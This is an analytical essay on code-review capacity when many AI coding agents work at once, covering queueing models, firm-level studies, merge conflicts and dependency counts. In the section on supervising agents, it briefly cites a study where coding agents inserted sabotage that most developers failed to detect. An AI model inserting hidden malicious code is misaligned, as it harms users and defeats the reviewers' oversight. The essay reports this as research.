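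Reviewers looking for passwords left in the code, or for faults in a calculation inside one service, can already work almost independently because they rarely need to know what their colleagues have found. Reviewers following a price from the catalogue to the invoice can't work this way unless each service has a contract, a checkable statement of what it accepts and returns. One reviewer can then check the invoicing service on the assumption that prices include tax, while a colleague checks that the pricing service includes it. Even then, the reviews stay independent only if corrections seldom change the contracts and each service has a competent reviewer available.

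### Splitting one service among several readers

Another way to shorten the chain is to have several people read each service on it. Two readers could each take 2,000 lines and finish in 6.7 hours, but each would know only half of the service. They would have to compare notes to find faults that involve both halves.

Brooks (1975) explains in *The Mythical Man-Month* why coordination time can grow faster than the team. If everyone must coordinate separately with everyone else, n people have n(n − 1)/2 pairs to coordinate, which is 15 pairs for six reviewers and 1,770 for sixty. If each pair talked for only 15 minutes, the conversations would take the sixty reviewers a total of 885 hours, more than the whole audit. But the reviewers of two unconnected services have little to discuss. If the sixty reviewers talked only about the system's 75 dependencies, for 15 minutes each, the conversations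 would take them a total of less than 40 hours.

Within a single service, everyone may well need to talk to everyone else. Suppose each reader spends an hour with each of the others:

| Readers of one service | Time to finish | Total reviewer-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 hours | 13.3 |
| 2 | 7.7 hours | 15.3 |
| 3 | 6.4 hours | 19.3 |
| 4 | 6.3 hours | 25.3 |
| 6 | 7.2 hours | 43.3 |

Each added reader saves less time than the one before, and a fourth saves almost none. With two readers for each service on the chain, S falls from 121 hours to 75, and the minimum for the team of six drops from 30 days to 24. A third reader would bring S down to 66 hours, but the extra meetings would raise the minimum for six people to 25 days. A team of sixty has hours to spare, so with a third reader it could finish sooner, in about 16 days.

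New reviewers also need training, which takes time from the people who already know the system. In Brooks's example, a manager adds two people to a three-person team that has fallen behind. One of the original members spends a month training them, so the project loses three person-months to unplanned training. Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which Brooks admits is an outrageous oversimplification. An audit is easier to divide than the programming projects Brooks had in mind, because its readers don't have to build something together. Still, a team that adds reviewers halfway through an audit should expect it to slow down before it speeds up.

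Using agents as readers would reduce the number of people who have to meet, but someone would still have to settle the agents' disagreements. The software developer Wes McKinney describes this problem in coding, where agent sessions may produce contradictory plans that a person has to reconcile. If one person must reconcile all the agents' findings on a service before the next review can start, that work becomes part of the critical path.

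### Why more code has produced few extra releases

Review is one of several stages between writing code and delivering software to users, and measurements of the whole process show that a large gain in writing code can produce only a small gain in software delivered. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, combining public activity with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. It covered autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; interactive agents, which work under a developer's supervision; and autonomous agents like those in the example.

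The researchers compared each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. They avoided comparisons with developers from the same year because some who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately. The table shows the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
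|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files edited | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work at the later stages, which AI had not sped up to the same extent. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the effort that goes into the next. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle wheels and frames. At one or above, adding more of one can keep raising output even if the other stays the same. At 0.25, additional code does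 little to make up for a lack of people to review, combine and release it.

In their model, if the output of one stage grows by a factor of A while human effort at the next stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of:

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. The weight of 0.75, also an estimate, means that a 1% increase in one stage's output initially raises the next stage's by about 0.75%. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts 54% more files, close to the measured 51%. Applying the formula four more times predicts 9% more releases, against a measured 10%. However large A becomes, the next stage's output can't rise by more than 59%. After four more stages, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, barely more than autocomplete's threefold increase in code would.

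This limit applies only if AI speeds up nothing except coding. Demirer and colleagues fitted the elasticity to the autocomplete results alone and assumed it was the same at every stage. For interactive agents, the formula predicts only about a third of the measured gains in files, commits and pull requests, probably because these agents also help with the later stages. They conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards release as the tools improve, but they don't treat the model as an exact description of software production.

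The study is also weaker evidence about code review than its explanation might suggest. The steepest fall, from 17.3 times as many lines to 3.9 times as many files, comes before anyone has opened a pull request for a colleague to review. Agents write wordier code, which could account for some of the fall, though the same pattern appears with autocomplete, where developers accept each suggestion themselves. The combined figure for releases includes no contribution from autonomous agents because the researchers could not measure their effect on releases. The release estimates also cover only developers who had already been publishing releases. The results are consistent with a shortage of human effort somewhere after code is written, but they can't show how much of that shortage is in review.

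In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer recommends smaller development teams, which have fewer communication problems, and more resources for merging, releasing and maintaining software. This would move people towards the work where there are too few of them. In the example, that could mean training some of the people who direct the agents to review the services that only one person understands.

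*The End of Code Review* goes further and proposes replacing mandatory human review with agents, arguing that they can already meet all of its goals at lower cost. If they could, W would no longer depend on how fast people read, and thirty agents could review the example's thirty services at once. But Anthropic's test of its own automated reviewer showed how much such tools can miss, so people would still have reason to check the riskiest services. Agents would also have to review checkout again if a correction to payments changed what checkout could rely on.

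## Reviewing while many agents work at once

Auditing the example system takes at least 30 days, even if the code stays the same while people read it. But the 20 agents keep working during the audit, and the six reviewers doing it must also read the 60 changes that arrive every day.

### More work than reading hours

Utilization is the hours of review work that arrive in a day divided by the hours available to do it. At 40 minutes a change, the day's 60 changes take 40 hours to review. The reviewers have 24 hours between them, so utilization is 167%. They finish 36 changes a day, and the other 24 join a backlog.

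The wait grows with the backlog. After four working weeks, 480 changes are waiting. If the reviewers always take the oldest first, a change submitted that day will wait more than 13 working days.

An audit makes the shortage worse. It uses 550 of the team's 720 reading hours over 30 days, which leaves enough time to read about one in seven new changes. In those 30 days the agents change 360,000 lines, three times the size of the system. If the edits were spread randomly across the code, only about 5% of the lines read on the first day would still be unedited on the last. Real edits cluster, so agents would rewrite some services several times and leave others unchanged. The auditors could read a saved copy of the code and then check what had changed since, but the difference could be almost as large as the system. Pausing the agents during the audit would delay 1,800 changes.

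The team can bring utilization below 100% by hiring or by slowing the agents. Ten reviewers would only match the arriving work, while thirteen would lower utilization to 77%. Six reviewers could keep up with nine agents, at 75% utilization.

Reviewers can also read faster. At 24 minutes a change, or 500 lines an hour, six people would get through all 60 changes a day. That speed is at the top of Smart Bear's recommended range, and it leaves no time to look at anything outside the change. Reviewers can speed up without anyone deciding that they should, because people with a growing queue tend to hurry. A short queue is therefore poor evidence that a team has enough reviewers.

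### Why changes wait even when reviewers have time to spare

Below 100%, the backlog stops growing without limit, but changes still have to wait. Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects the wait to the number of open changes:

open changes = changes arriving per day × average days each stays open

If 60 changes arrive a day and each takes half a day from submission to approval, about 30 are open at any time. This relationship, known as Little's law, holds for any order of work and any mix of large and small changes, as long as the queue is stable over the period measured. A manager can also use it to estimate approval time from the number of open changes. If 120 are open and 60 arrive a day, approval takes two days on average.

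Little's law doesn't predict how long the wait will be. For that, suppose one reviewer has a separate queue, changes arrive at random, and review times vary widely around their average. Let ρ be the reviewer's utilization. Over a long period, the number of changes on hand goes from n to n + 1 exactly as often as it falls from n + 1 to n. It follows that the reviewer has n + 1 changes on hand ρ times as often as n. The chance of having exactly n is then (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, and the average number on hand is ρ/(1 − ρ). A new change waits for all of them:

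average wait = average review time × ρ/(1 − ρ)

At 50% utilization, the wait equals one review time. It rises to four review times at 80%, nine at 90% and 99 at 99%. The wait grows because reviewers can't use idle time in the morning to review changes that arrive in the afternoon. As the team gets closer to full load, it has fewer quiet periods to clear the backlog from busy ones.

The wait also depends on whether reviewers can take each other's work. The table applies the formula to the example, with the 60 changes divided evenly among the reviewers. The last column uses Erlang C, the standard formula for several people serving one queue.

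| Reviewers | Utilization | Average wait, separate queues | Average wait, one shared queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 167% | no limit | no limit |
| 10 | 100% | no limit | no limit |
| 11 | 91% | 6.7 hours | 27 minutes |
| 12 | 83% | 3.3 hours | 9 minutes |
| 13 | 77% | 2.2 hours | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 50% | 40 minutes | under a minute |

These figures are in reading hours. Each reviewer has four a day, so 6.7 hours is 1.7 working days. With separate queues, the waits would be half as long if every review took exactly 40 minutes. Waits would be longer if the agents submitted in bursts, for example after running overnight.

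The example's reviewers share one queue, so any free reviewer can take the next change. Members of a real team know different services, so their reviews are closer to separate queues, and the team needs more spare capacity to keep the wait the same.

Thirteen reviewers can also fall short, because the 40 hours covers only one reading of each change. If a quarter of all readings end in a request for corrections, and the reviewer rereads the whole change each time, 60 changes need 80 readings. Those readings take 53 hours, but thirteen people have only 52. Three changes a day that each need a five-hour check of neighbouring services would also exceed the team's available hours. *Queue & AI* (2026) opens with a similar scenario, in which a software team's first quarterly report after adopting an AI assistant looks encouraging, but six months later the review queues have lengthened and bug-fix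 requests have grown as defects come back from later stages.

### Slower reviews at 655 firms

The best evidence on what happens to review in practice comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). The paper uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover code changes, calendars, and tasks in Jira, a program for assigning and tracking work.

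The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so the economists could compare each firm's change after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted them. The comparison is fair if the firms would have changed in similar ways without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and trials delayed some firms more than others, for reasons that had little to do with their growth.

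The August version of the paper put the rise in changes after firms adopted agents at 23%, using data up to March 2026. The November version extends the data to August 2026 and covers 445 million recorded events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. The newsletter writer Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports its estimates:

| After a firm adopts coding agents | Estimated effect |
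|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Changes submitted | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Jira tasks completed | +13.7%, borderline significance |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

On these figures, review became much slower but not more superficial. Review labour grew slightly faster than the number of changes, so each change received about 6% more labour. Comments per change rose more than lines per change, which implies roughly 30% more comments per line, whereas Bodkin and colleagues found a fall in public repositories. These calculations are approximate because they multiply separate estimates. Automated reviewers also wrote some of the comments, since 79.1% of the firms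 had adopted such tools, but according to Woodruff, people still did most of the reviewing and commenting.

Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams respond to large amounts of AI-written code by approving it without real scrutiny. After reading the paper, Woodruff withdrew that claim and now describes review as a safeguard that works under heavy load. The evidence justifies this change because it covers far more companies than any other study of the question and follows them over time, and the data on bug reports, comments and labour all support the same conclusion.

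It is less clear how far the result extends to a team like the one in the example. The firms absorbed about a third more changes by moving people from coding to review, but the example's team would have to increase its reading hours by two thirds just to stop the backlog growing. The result is also an average over 655 firms, and review could have broken down at some of them. Woodruff points out that companies that pay to measure their engineering are probably more disciplined than most.

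The bug reports are the weakest part of the evidence. Jira reports include only faults that someone noticed and wrote down, and the paper has no data on outages or other serious incidents. A rare fault in payments could do more harm than a hundred ordinary bugs and barely change the count. Faults that agents introduced in the summer of 2026 may also have surfaced after the data ended. In one of the economists' 21 interviews, an engineer said that AI-generated code had caused outages and that the company then required senior approval for all such code.

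Results from a single company make the flat bug count harder to interpret. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to double the number of changes they merged per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there and found that they had nearly reached the target ten months later. By then, agents or other AI tools had written about 90% of the changes. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before, automated reviewers covered more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet developers did not undo or fix merged changes any more often.

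Defect measures stayed flat both at the Jellyfish firms, where comments per change rose, and at this company, where a larger share of human approvals came without comment. Cleaner code and automated reviewers might explain this, as they might explain the falling comment rates in public projects. The measures may also miss the kinds of fault that careful reading prevents. Either way, a steady bug count doesn't show that human reading keeps it steady.

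Differences in load may explain the difference in comments. A reviewer who is busy half the time can take on a third more work and still have time to spare, but twice the work would fill every hour. This is a guess, since He et al. studied only one company, with unlimited AI budgets and strong encouragement to use them. Still, it suggests that a team should watch comments and review times as its agents multiply, rather than wait for bug reports to rise.

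Such records can't explain why a reviewer has stopped commenting. To find out, a company could adapt the method used in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). The researchers interviewed 24 developers who had all reviewed code professionally before they began receiving AI-written changes, so the developers could compare the two periods. The researchers asked them about difficulties, changes in their reviewing habits and what they wanted their tools to do, then used a survey to test how widely the answers applied.

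Other surveys and records also suggest that review is the constraint. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells automated review and benefits from the finding that review is a bottleneck. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), from the newsletter of the testing company CircleCI, uses records of more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026 instead of opinions, though CircleCI has an interest too. Daily activity on unmerged lines of work had risen 40% since the first quarter, but most teams were not delivering any faster.

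The Harvard estimates imply a similar accumulation. If there are 35.7% more changes and each takes 56.1% longer to approve, then by Little's law about 2.1 times as many changes are awaiting approval at any moment. Users seem to have gained little from the extra work so far. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces but no increase in total use.

The economists' projections show how strong the pressure to speed up review could become. In their model, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace and 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. Smaller changes and better tests would make review faster. But a company could shorten its approval times just as much by letting more changes through automatically, and Woodruff warns that the two would look identical on a dashboard.

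People already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the firms' reviews, which limits how quickly hiring can help. This arrangement resembles the separate queues in the table above, where a team of thirteen waits more than two hours for a review, compared with four minutes in a shared queue.

### Approvals that go out of date

A long wait also makes the approval that follows less reliable. A reviewer approves one version of a change against one version of the shared code, and the approval becomes stale if either changes before the merge.

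In the simpler case, an agent edits its own change after approval, perhaps to fix a failing test, so the reviewer has never seen the final version. A team can set GitHub to cancel approvals automatically when this happens, but the change then needs another review. In the example, each repeat review takes up to 40 more minutes, when reviewers already have too little time.

Edits to the surrounding code are harder to handle because the approved change looks the same as before. In the example, if a change merges one working day after its approval and the other agents' work merges as fast as it arrives, about 60 other changes will have merged first. The backlog causes the same problem before approval. The change that waits 13 days for a reviewer started from code that has since received 480 other changes, with 96,000 edited lines. Some of the agent's initial assumptions about the system will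 no longer be true.

A team could require every change to include the latest shared code and pass its tests again before merging. But each merge then makes all the other open changes out of date, so agents must update and retest them. With 20 open changes, most of this work is wasted, since another merge often comes before the tests finish.

A merge queue avoids the repetition by putting approved changes in a fixed order. A program takes the first change, combines it with the current shared code, runs the tests and merges it if they pass. It then tests the second change on top of the first. Each change must pass its tests in the exact combination that customers will get before it can join the shared code.

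Testing one change at a time may be too slow. If the tests take 15 minutes, 60 changes need 15 hours. Merge queues therefore assume that the changes at the front will pass and test several combinations at once: the first change alone, the first two together, the first three together, and so on. When a change fails, the queue removes it and reruns the tests for everything behind it. Queues can also test changes in batches. If each change has a 5% chance of failing, a batch of ten passes about 60% of the time, and the queue has to split the batches that fail to find the faulty changes.

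Nobody reviews the code again when a merge queue reruns the tests on a new combination of changes. The approval still applies to the older combination, so any fault the tests don't cover gets merged.

### Changes that merge cleanly and break the software

When two changes edit the same lines differently, the merging program reports a text conflict and stops until someone resolves it. In a semantic conflict, the changes merge without warning, but the software no longer works.

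Suppose an agent changes the example's payment service to accept amounts in pence instead of pounds, and updates every service that sends it an amount. A second agent, which started from the same version of the code, adds refunds to the order service, with code that sends the payment service the refund amount in pounds. The agents have edited different files. Each change is correct for the version it started from, so a careful reviewer would be right to approve either one. After both merge, a customer who is owed £20 receives 20 pence.

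A merge queue would catch this if a test sent a refund through the real payment code. But many tests use a simple stand-in for the other service, because it is faster and never charges a real card. The stand-in would still accept amounts in pounds, so the test would pass.

Any two tasks that are open at once might conflict, so the opportunities multiply like the conversations between reviewers: n open tasks make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for five tasks and 190 for 20. If each pair has a probability q of conflicting, and the pairs are independent, the chance of at least one conflict is:

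1 − (1 − q)^(n(n − 1)/2)

If q is 1%, a value assumed for illustration, the chance of at least one conflict is about 10% for five tasks and 85% for 20. These figures also assume that conflicts are independent, which is unrealistic because an agent that renames a widely used function may conflict with a dozen tasks at once. Such clustering makes days without conflicts more likely and increases the number of conflicts on the worst days, but 20 tasks still average 1.9 conflicts among their 190 pairs.

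The 85% also applies to only one set of 20 tasks. The agents finish 60 tasks a day, and each new task overlaps with about 19 that are already open. That makes 1,140 pairs a day, and if 1% of them conflict, about 11 conflicts a day.

Slow review increases the number of conflicts. A change that waits a day for approval stays open while 60 more tasks begin, any of which might contradict it. Each new task then overlaps with about 79 earlier ones, and the expected number of conflicts rises from 11 a day to 47. This gives a team a reason to shorten its queue even if nobody minds waiting. At the Jellyfish firms, where the number of changes awaiting approval roughly doubled, the number of pairs among them would have more than quadrupled.

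Most measurements of real conflict rates are of text conflicts. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Karthik, 2026) examined the timing of 33,596 changes made by agents in 2,807 repositories. In 40.2% of the repositories, at least two agents' changes were open at the same time, and these overlapping changes made up 79.4% of the total. It is therefore already normal for agents to work at the same time, even outside the companies that run large fleets of them.

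To measure conflicts, Karthik took one pair of overlapping changes from each of 747 repositories and replayed the merge. When the two changes came from different agent products, 41.7% of the pairs had a text conflict, a significantly higher rate than when both came from the same product. That figure comes from at most 122 pairs, because only 122 repositories had overlapping changes from different products. *AgenticFlict* (2026), a larger collection of merge conflicts in agents' changes, also found that rates varied considerably by product, with a particularly clear gap between GitHub's Copilot and OpenAI's Codex.

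The 41.7% rate is for text conflicts, so it doesn't show that the 1% assumed in the example is too low. The merging program reports text conflicts, and agents can often resolve them. They take time to resolve but seldom reach customers unnoticed. The rate of semantic conflicts could be much lower or, where agents work on closely related services, uncomfortably high. A team can get a minimum figure for its own system by replaying merges of recent overlapping changes, as Karthik did, and then running the full tests on each clean result. Any pair of changes that pass separately but fail together is a semantic conflict. The figure is a minimum because the tests will miss some conflicts, as they would have missed the refund in pounds.

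### Coordinating hundreds of agents

Coordinating agents should reduce conflicts if those conflicts arise because agents don't know what the others are doing. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin, writing for Cursor, describes several ways the company tried to coordinate hundreds of agents on a single project.

At first, Cursor gave all the agents equal status and had them share a file that listed the tasks. An agent would check the file, claim a task and record its progress. To prevent two agents from claiming the same task, Cursor added a lock, which allows only one agent at a time to update the file. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and some updated the file without it. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for it, as they would for a single overloaded reviewer.

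Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more reliable. But with no agent in charge, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the project made no progress for long periods.

The design that worked divided the agents by role. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and each worker completed one task without regard to the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. Hundreds of workers added code to one shared version with what Lin calls minimal conflicts, though Lin gives no rate. The planners presumably kept related edits apart, and the workers merged as soon as they finished, so their changes were not open long enough to overlap with many others.

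They could merge that quickly because nobody reviewed the changes first. Cursor originally included an integrator, an agent that handled quality control and resolved conflicts, but removed it because it created more bottlenecks than it solved. The experiment shows that hundreds of agents can work together without constantly getting in each other's way, but not that people can inspect the result at anything like the same speed. The agents wrote a web browser of more than a million lines in close to a week. At 300 lines an hour, the example's six reviewers would need about 139 working days to read it.

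A second project had more at stake because it replaced a basic framework in Cursor's own product. Over three weeks, the agents added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. The result passed the automatic tests, but Lin says it "still needs careful review". Six reviewers would need 37 working days to read just the added lines. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in these experiments, which has probably sped up the writing but not the reading.

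### Supervising agents as they work

People can also try to catch problems while an agent is still working. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers at a research organization who regularly run several agents at once, most commonly three. The developers used extra monitors, written logs and homemade dashboards to monitor their agents, but they still failed to notice when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and they lost track of which one was doing what. One who ran five or six agents was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect".

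The example's 20 agents would need about seven supervisors if each one handled three agents. If the six reviewers also had to supervise, they would spend less than four hours a day reading.

People can't read code as fast as agents write it. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Even 20 lines a minute is 1,200 an hour, which is too fast to count as reading by Smart Bear's standard.

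The researchers identified five practices from the interviews: planning the tasks and their dependencies, isolating agents from each other, logging what each has done, observing their progress, and triaging, or deciding which agent needs attention first. They built a tool, ParallelPilot, to support these practices with a planning screen, an automatic log and a dashboard. Sixteen developers then completed matched sets of short coding tasks with and without the tool.

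With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and, at their busiest, supervised one more agent on average. They also said keeping track took less effort, and 14 of the 16 preferred the tool to their usual setup. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. They could see better what the agents were doing, but did not find it easier to judge whether the work was right.

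Long and colleagues cite a study that suggests how large that gap can be. Of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, 94% failed to detect sabotage that the agent had inserted. Even among those who saw an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

Better supervision could therefore add to the reviewers' load. If the 63% gain on short tasks also held for the example's agents, 98 changes a day would arrive instead of 60, and utilization would rise from 167% to 272%. Long and colleagues recommend that future tools combine the overview with quick ways to reach the code and other evidence behind it, so that a supervisor can immediately check anything that looks odd.

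## Counting the connections and combinations to check

The number of possible conflicts between open tasks grows with the square of the number of tasks. The work of auditing services usually doesn't grow this way, because most services in a large system never call each other. An estimate of that work depends on whether the planner counts the connections that exist, those that could exist, or the conditions that could occur together.

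### Four counts for the same system

| Count | Formula for n services | 30 services | 60 services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing dependencies | none; someone has to count them | 75 | 150 to 305 |
| Possible pairs | n(n − 1)/2 | 435 | 1,770 |
| Possible groups of three | n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 | 4,060 | 34,220 |
| Joint states, with three conditions per service | 3ⁿ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10²⁸ |

The 550-hour audit includes only the 75 existing dependencies, at two hours each. Checking all 435 pairs at the same pace would take 870 hours, more than the entire audit.

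Some of the other 360 pairs may still be worth checking, because services can affect each other without exchanging requests. In *Complexity at Scale*, Winchester, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed two weeks of monitoring records from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, where the average machine ran 15 service copies. A service that uses up its machine's processing power can slow down another service on that machine that it never calls, and a list of dependencies would not show the connection.

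A fault can also depend on three services. If payments is slow, checkout may send the same charge again, but the customer pays twice only if the service that catches duplicates is down at the same time. At two hours each, checking every group of three services would take 8,120 hours, or about 338 working days for the team of six.

A joint state is the condition of every service at one moment. If each of the 30 services can be normal, slow or down, there are 3³⁰ joint states, or about 206 trillion, and each extra service triples the number. A computer testing a million states per second would need six and a half years to test them all. But the code is the same 120,000 lines in every state, so the number of states doesn't affect how long the code takes to read.

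### Paths through the dependencies

An auditor who follows a price from the catalogue to the invoice traces a path, or chain of dependencies. Even a modest number of dependencies can create a great many paths.

Suppose the example's services form eight layers, with the shop's web page alone at the top, four services in each of the next six layers, and five at the bottom. Every service above the bottom layer relies on three services in the layer below. That makes 30 services, 75 dependencies and a longest chain of eight, as in the example. A path from the web page to the bottom has three choices at each of seven steps, so there are 3⁷ = 2,187 paths. Another layer of four services would add only 12 dependencies but would triple the number of paths.

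The auditor can often avoid tracing every path, because the paths reuse the same 75 dependencies. For example, the auditor can check once for each dependency whether prices include tax, and the answer holds on every path through it. Other properties depend on the whole path. Each service may respond quickly enough for the service that called it, but the delays can add up until the customer stops waiting.

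Real requests tend to take short paths. *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) examined 6.5 million recorded requests for three functions of Meta's products. The typical request went two to four levels deep, and 99% went no deeper than six, but the deepest reached 19. The records understate the depth somewhat, because the monitoring system was more likely to cut off deep paths.

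The variety of routes that requests take is harder to manage. At Alibaba, Winchester and colleagues found almost 80 million different sets of calls between services, ignoring differences in order or repetition. Most functions had one dominant set. Where that set accounted for more than three quarters of a function's requests, 35% of the rarer sets shared less than half of their calls with it, and 15% shared none. A reviewer who traces only the usual route may therefore learn nothing about a rare one.

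### Does the work grow with the square of the number of services?

Doubling the number of services roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs. Audit time depends on how many of those pairs have a dependency.

If each service still averages 2.5 dependencies, 60 services have 150. Reading the services' 240,000 lines of code takes 800 hours and checking the dependencies takes 300. The total is 1,100 hours, twice as long as for a system half the size.

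The work grows faster if density, the share of possible pairs that have a dependency, stays constant. In the example, density is 75 out of 435, or 17%. At 60 services there are 1,770 possible pairs, so the same density gives about 305 dependencies, and the audit takes about 1,410 hours.

| Services | Dependencies at 2.5 per service | Audit hours | Dependencies at constant density | Audit hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
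| 30 | 75 | 550 | 75 | 550 |
| 60 | 150 | 1,100 | 305 | 1,410 |
| 300 | 750 | 5,500 | 7,730 | 19,500 |

Even at constant density, doubling the number of services in the example multiplies the work by 2.6 rather than four, because the time to read the code only doubles. Above about 78 services, checking dependencies takes longer than reading code, and as more services are added, the total gets closer to growing with the square of their number. At 300 services, the estimates under the two assumptions differ by 14,000 hours.

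### What large companies' systems look like

Published data suggest that density falls as systems grow. Huye and colleagues counted 18,500 services at Meta on one day in December 2022, with 393,622 dependencies between them. That is about 21 dependencies per service, although the paper's summary gives a looser total of "over 180,000", which could mean as few as ten per service. At the example's density, the same services would have had about 29.5 million dependencies.

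Winchester and colleagues counted 64,751 services and 543,948 dependencies at Alibaba, or 8.4 dependencies per service. Alibaba had 3.5 times as many services as Meta, but its dependency graph was only about a tenth as dense. At both companies, the median service called four others. They infer that a new service usually connects to only a few existing ones, whatever the size of the system.

This compares two companies rather than tracking one as it grows, and the companies may define a service differently. On an average day, about 60% of Meta's services were machine-learning models that one internal platform had registered as separate services. Some of Alibaba's records are also inconsistent. According to the DOCC Lab, a research group at Tufts University, discarding them leaves only about 86% of the 2022 records usable.

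Data that follow one system over time would settle the question better, but they are scarce. Bakhtin (2025), in *Temporal Network Analysis of Microservice Architectural Degradation*, reports that the most complete history available to the project covered 42 services at seven points in time. Zabardast, Paudel and Gonzalez-Huerta (2026), in *The Dependency Black Hole*, cite a study of Spinnaker, an open-source tool for releasing software, in which dependencies increased by 28.6% over 17 releases. That figure is consistent with either assumption, because the number of services may have grown too.

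On this evidence, a planner should not expect audit time to grow with the square of the number of services. But they also should not assume a constant 2.5 dependencies per service, because the averages at Meta and Alibaba are several times higher. The number per service may rise as a system grows from dozens of services to thousands.

### Services that many others rely on

Even when the average is low, a few services can have thousands of connections. Half of Alibaba's services had no more than two others calling them, but one had 13,030, about a fifth of the system. At Meta, the service with the most callers, which stored passwords and other credentials, had 14,084.

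Zabardast and colleagues found the same imbalance in an industrial product with 267 services. Most had few dependencies, while a small core handled functions like logins, permissions and shared settings. The researchers suggest that new services tend to connect to those that many others already use, which concentrates dependencies further. In discussions held every two weeks, the company's engineers and managers agreed that new services tended to connect to this core early. The researchers have not yet measured the process over time, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

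If each new service adds one connection to each of these two hubs, logins and settings, the total number of dependencies grows in proportion to the number of services, not to its square. But a change to a hub takes longer to review as more services rely on it. In the example, checking the direct effects of a change takes five hours on average. Checking a change to the store of settings would take 50 hours if 25 of the 30 services relied on it, and 100 hours if 50 of 60 did.

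The number of dependencies a team finds depends on how long it watches for them. One Alibaba service had the 26th-highest number of callers over the two weeks but ranked only 4,809th by its average number of callers in a single minute, so a short observation would have missed most of them. The count also needs regular updates. Only 40% of the services that Huye and colleagues saw at Meta over 22 months existed for the whole period, excluding services with unusual naming schemes, such as the machine-learning models.

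### Most recorded failures need few conditions

Testing all 206 trillion joint states would be necessary only if some failures required all 30 services to be in particular conditions at once. Recorded failures depend on far fewer conditions.

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined how many conditions had to coincide before software failed. An interaction fault causes a failure only when two or more services, settings or events combine. If no fault in a system needs more than, say, four conditions to cause a failure, testing every combination of four is as effective as testing everything.

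The evidence comes from several kinds of software, including 15 years of medical device recalls, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Researchers planted the errors in one program, but the errors in the others occurred naturally, according to NIST, the US government's standards institute. The Engineer's *NIST updates debugging software* reports that 70% to 95% of failures needed only two variables to interact, and practically all needed six or fewer. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) had not yet seen a fault that needed seven. NIST's *Our Research Program* still gives six as the maximum, after thousands of failure reports.

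The maximum of six comes from past failures and is not guaranteed to hold for the next system. Failures that need many conditions are rare and hard to reproduce, so engineers may be less likely to diagnose and record them. The core studies also date from the early 2000s, long before agents wrote software. Still, the pattern recurs across very different programs. NIST says that in multiple studies, testing all combinations of four to six conditions found every fault that exhaustive testing found.

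### Testing every pair with 22 tests

Testing all small combinations takes relatively few tests, because each test covers many combinations at once. Four services with three conditions each have 81 joint states, but the nine tests in the table below include every pair of conditions for every pair of services.

| Test | Pricing | Payments | Delivery | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | normal | normal | normal |
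| 2 | slow | slow | slow | normal |
| 3 | down | down | down | normal |
| 4 | normal | slow | down | slow |
| 5 | slow | down | normal | slow |
| 6 | down | normal | slow | slow |
| 7 | normal | down | slow | down |
| 8 | slow | normal | down | down |
| 9 | down | slow | normal | down |

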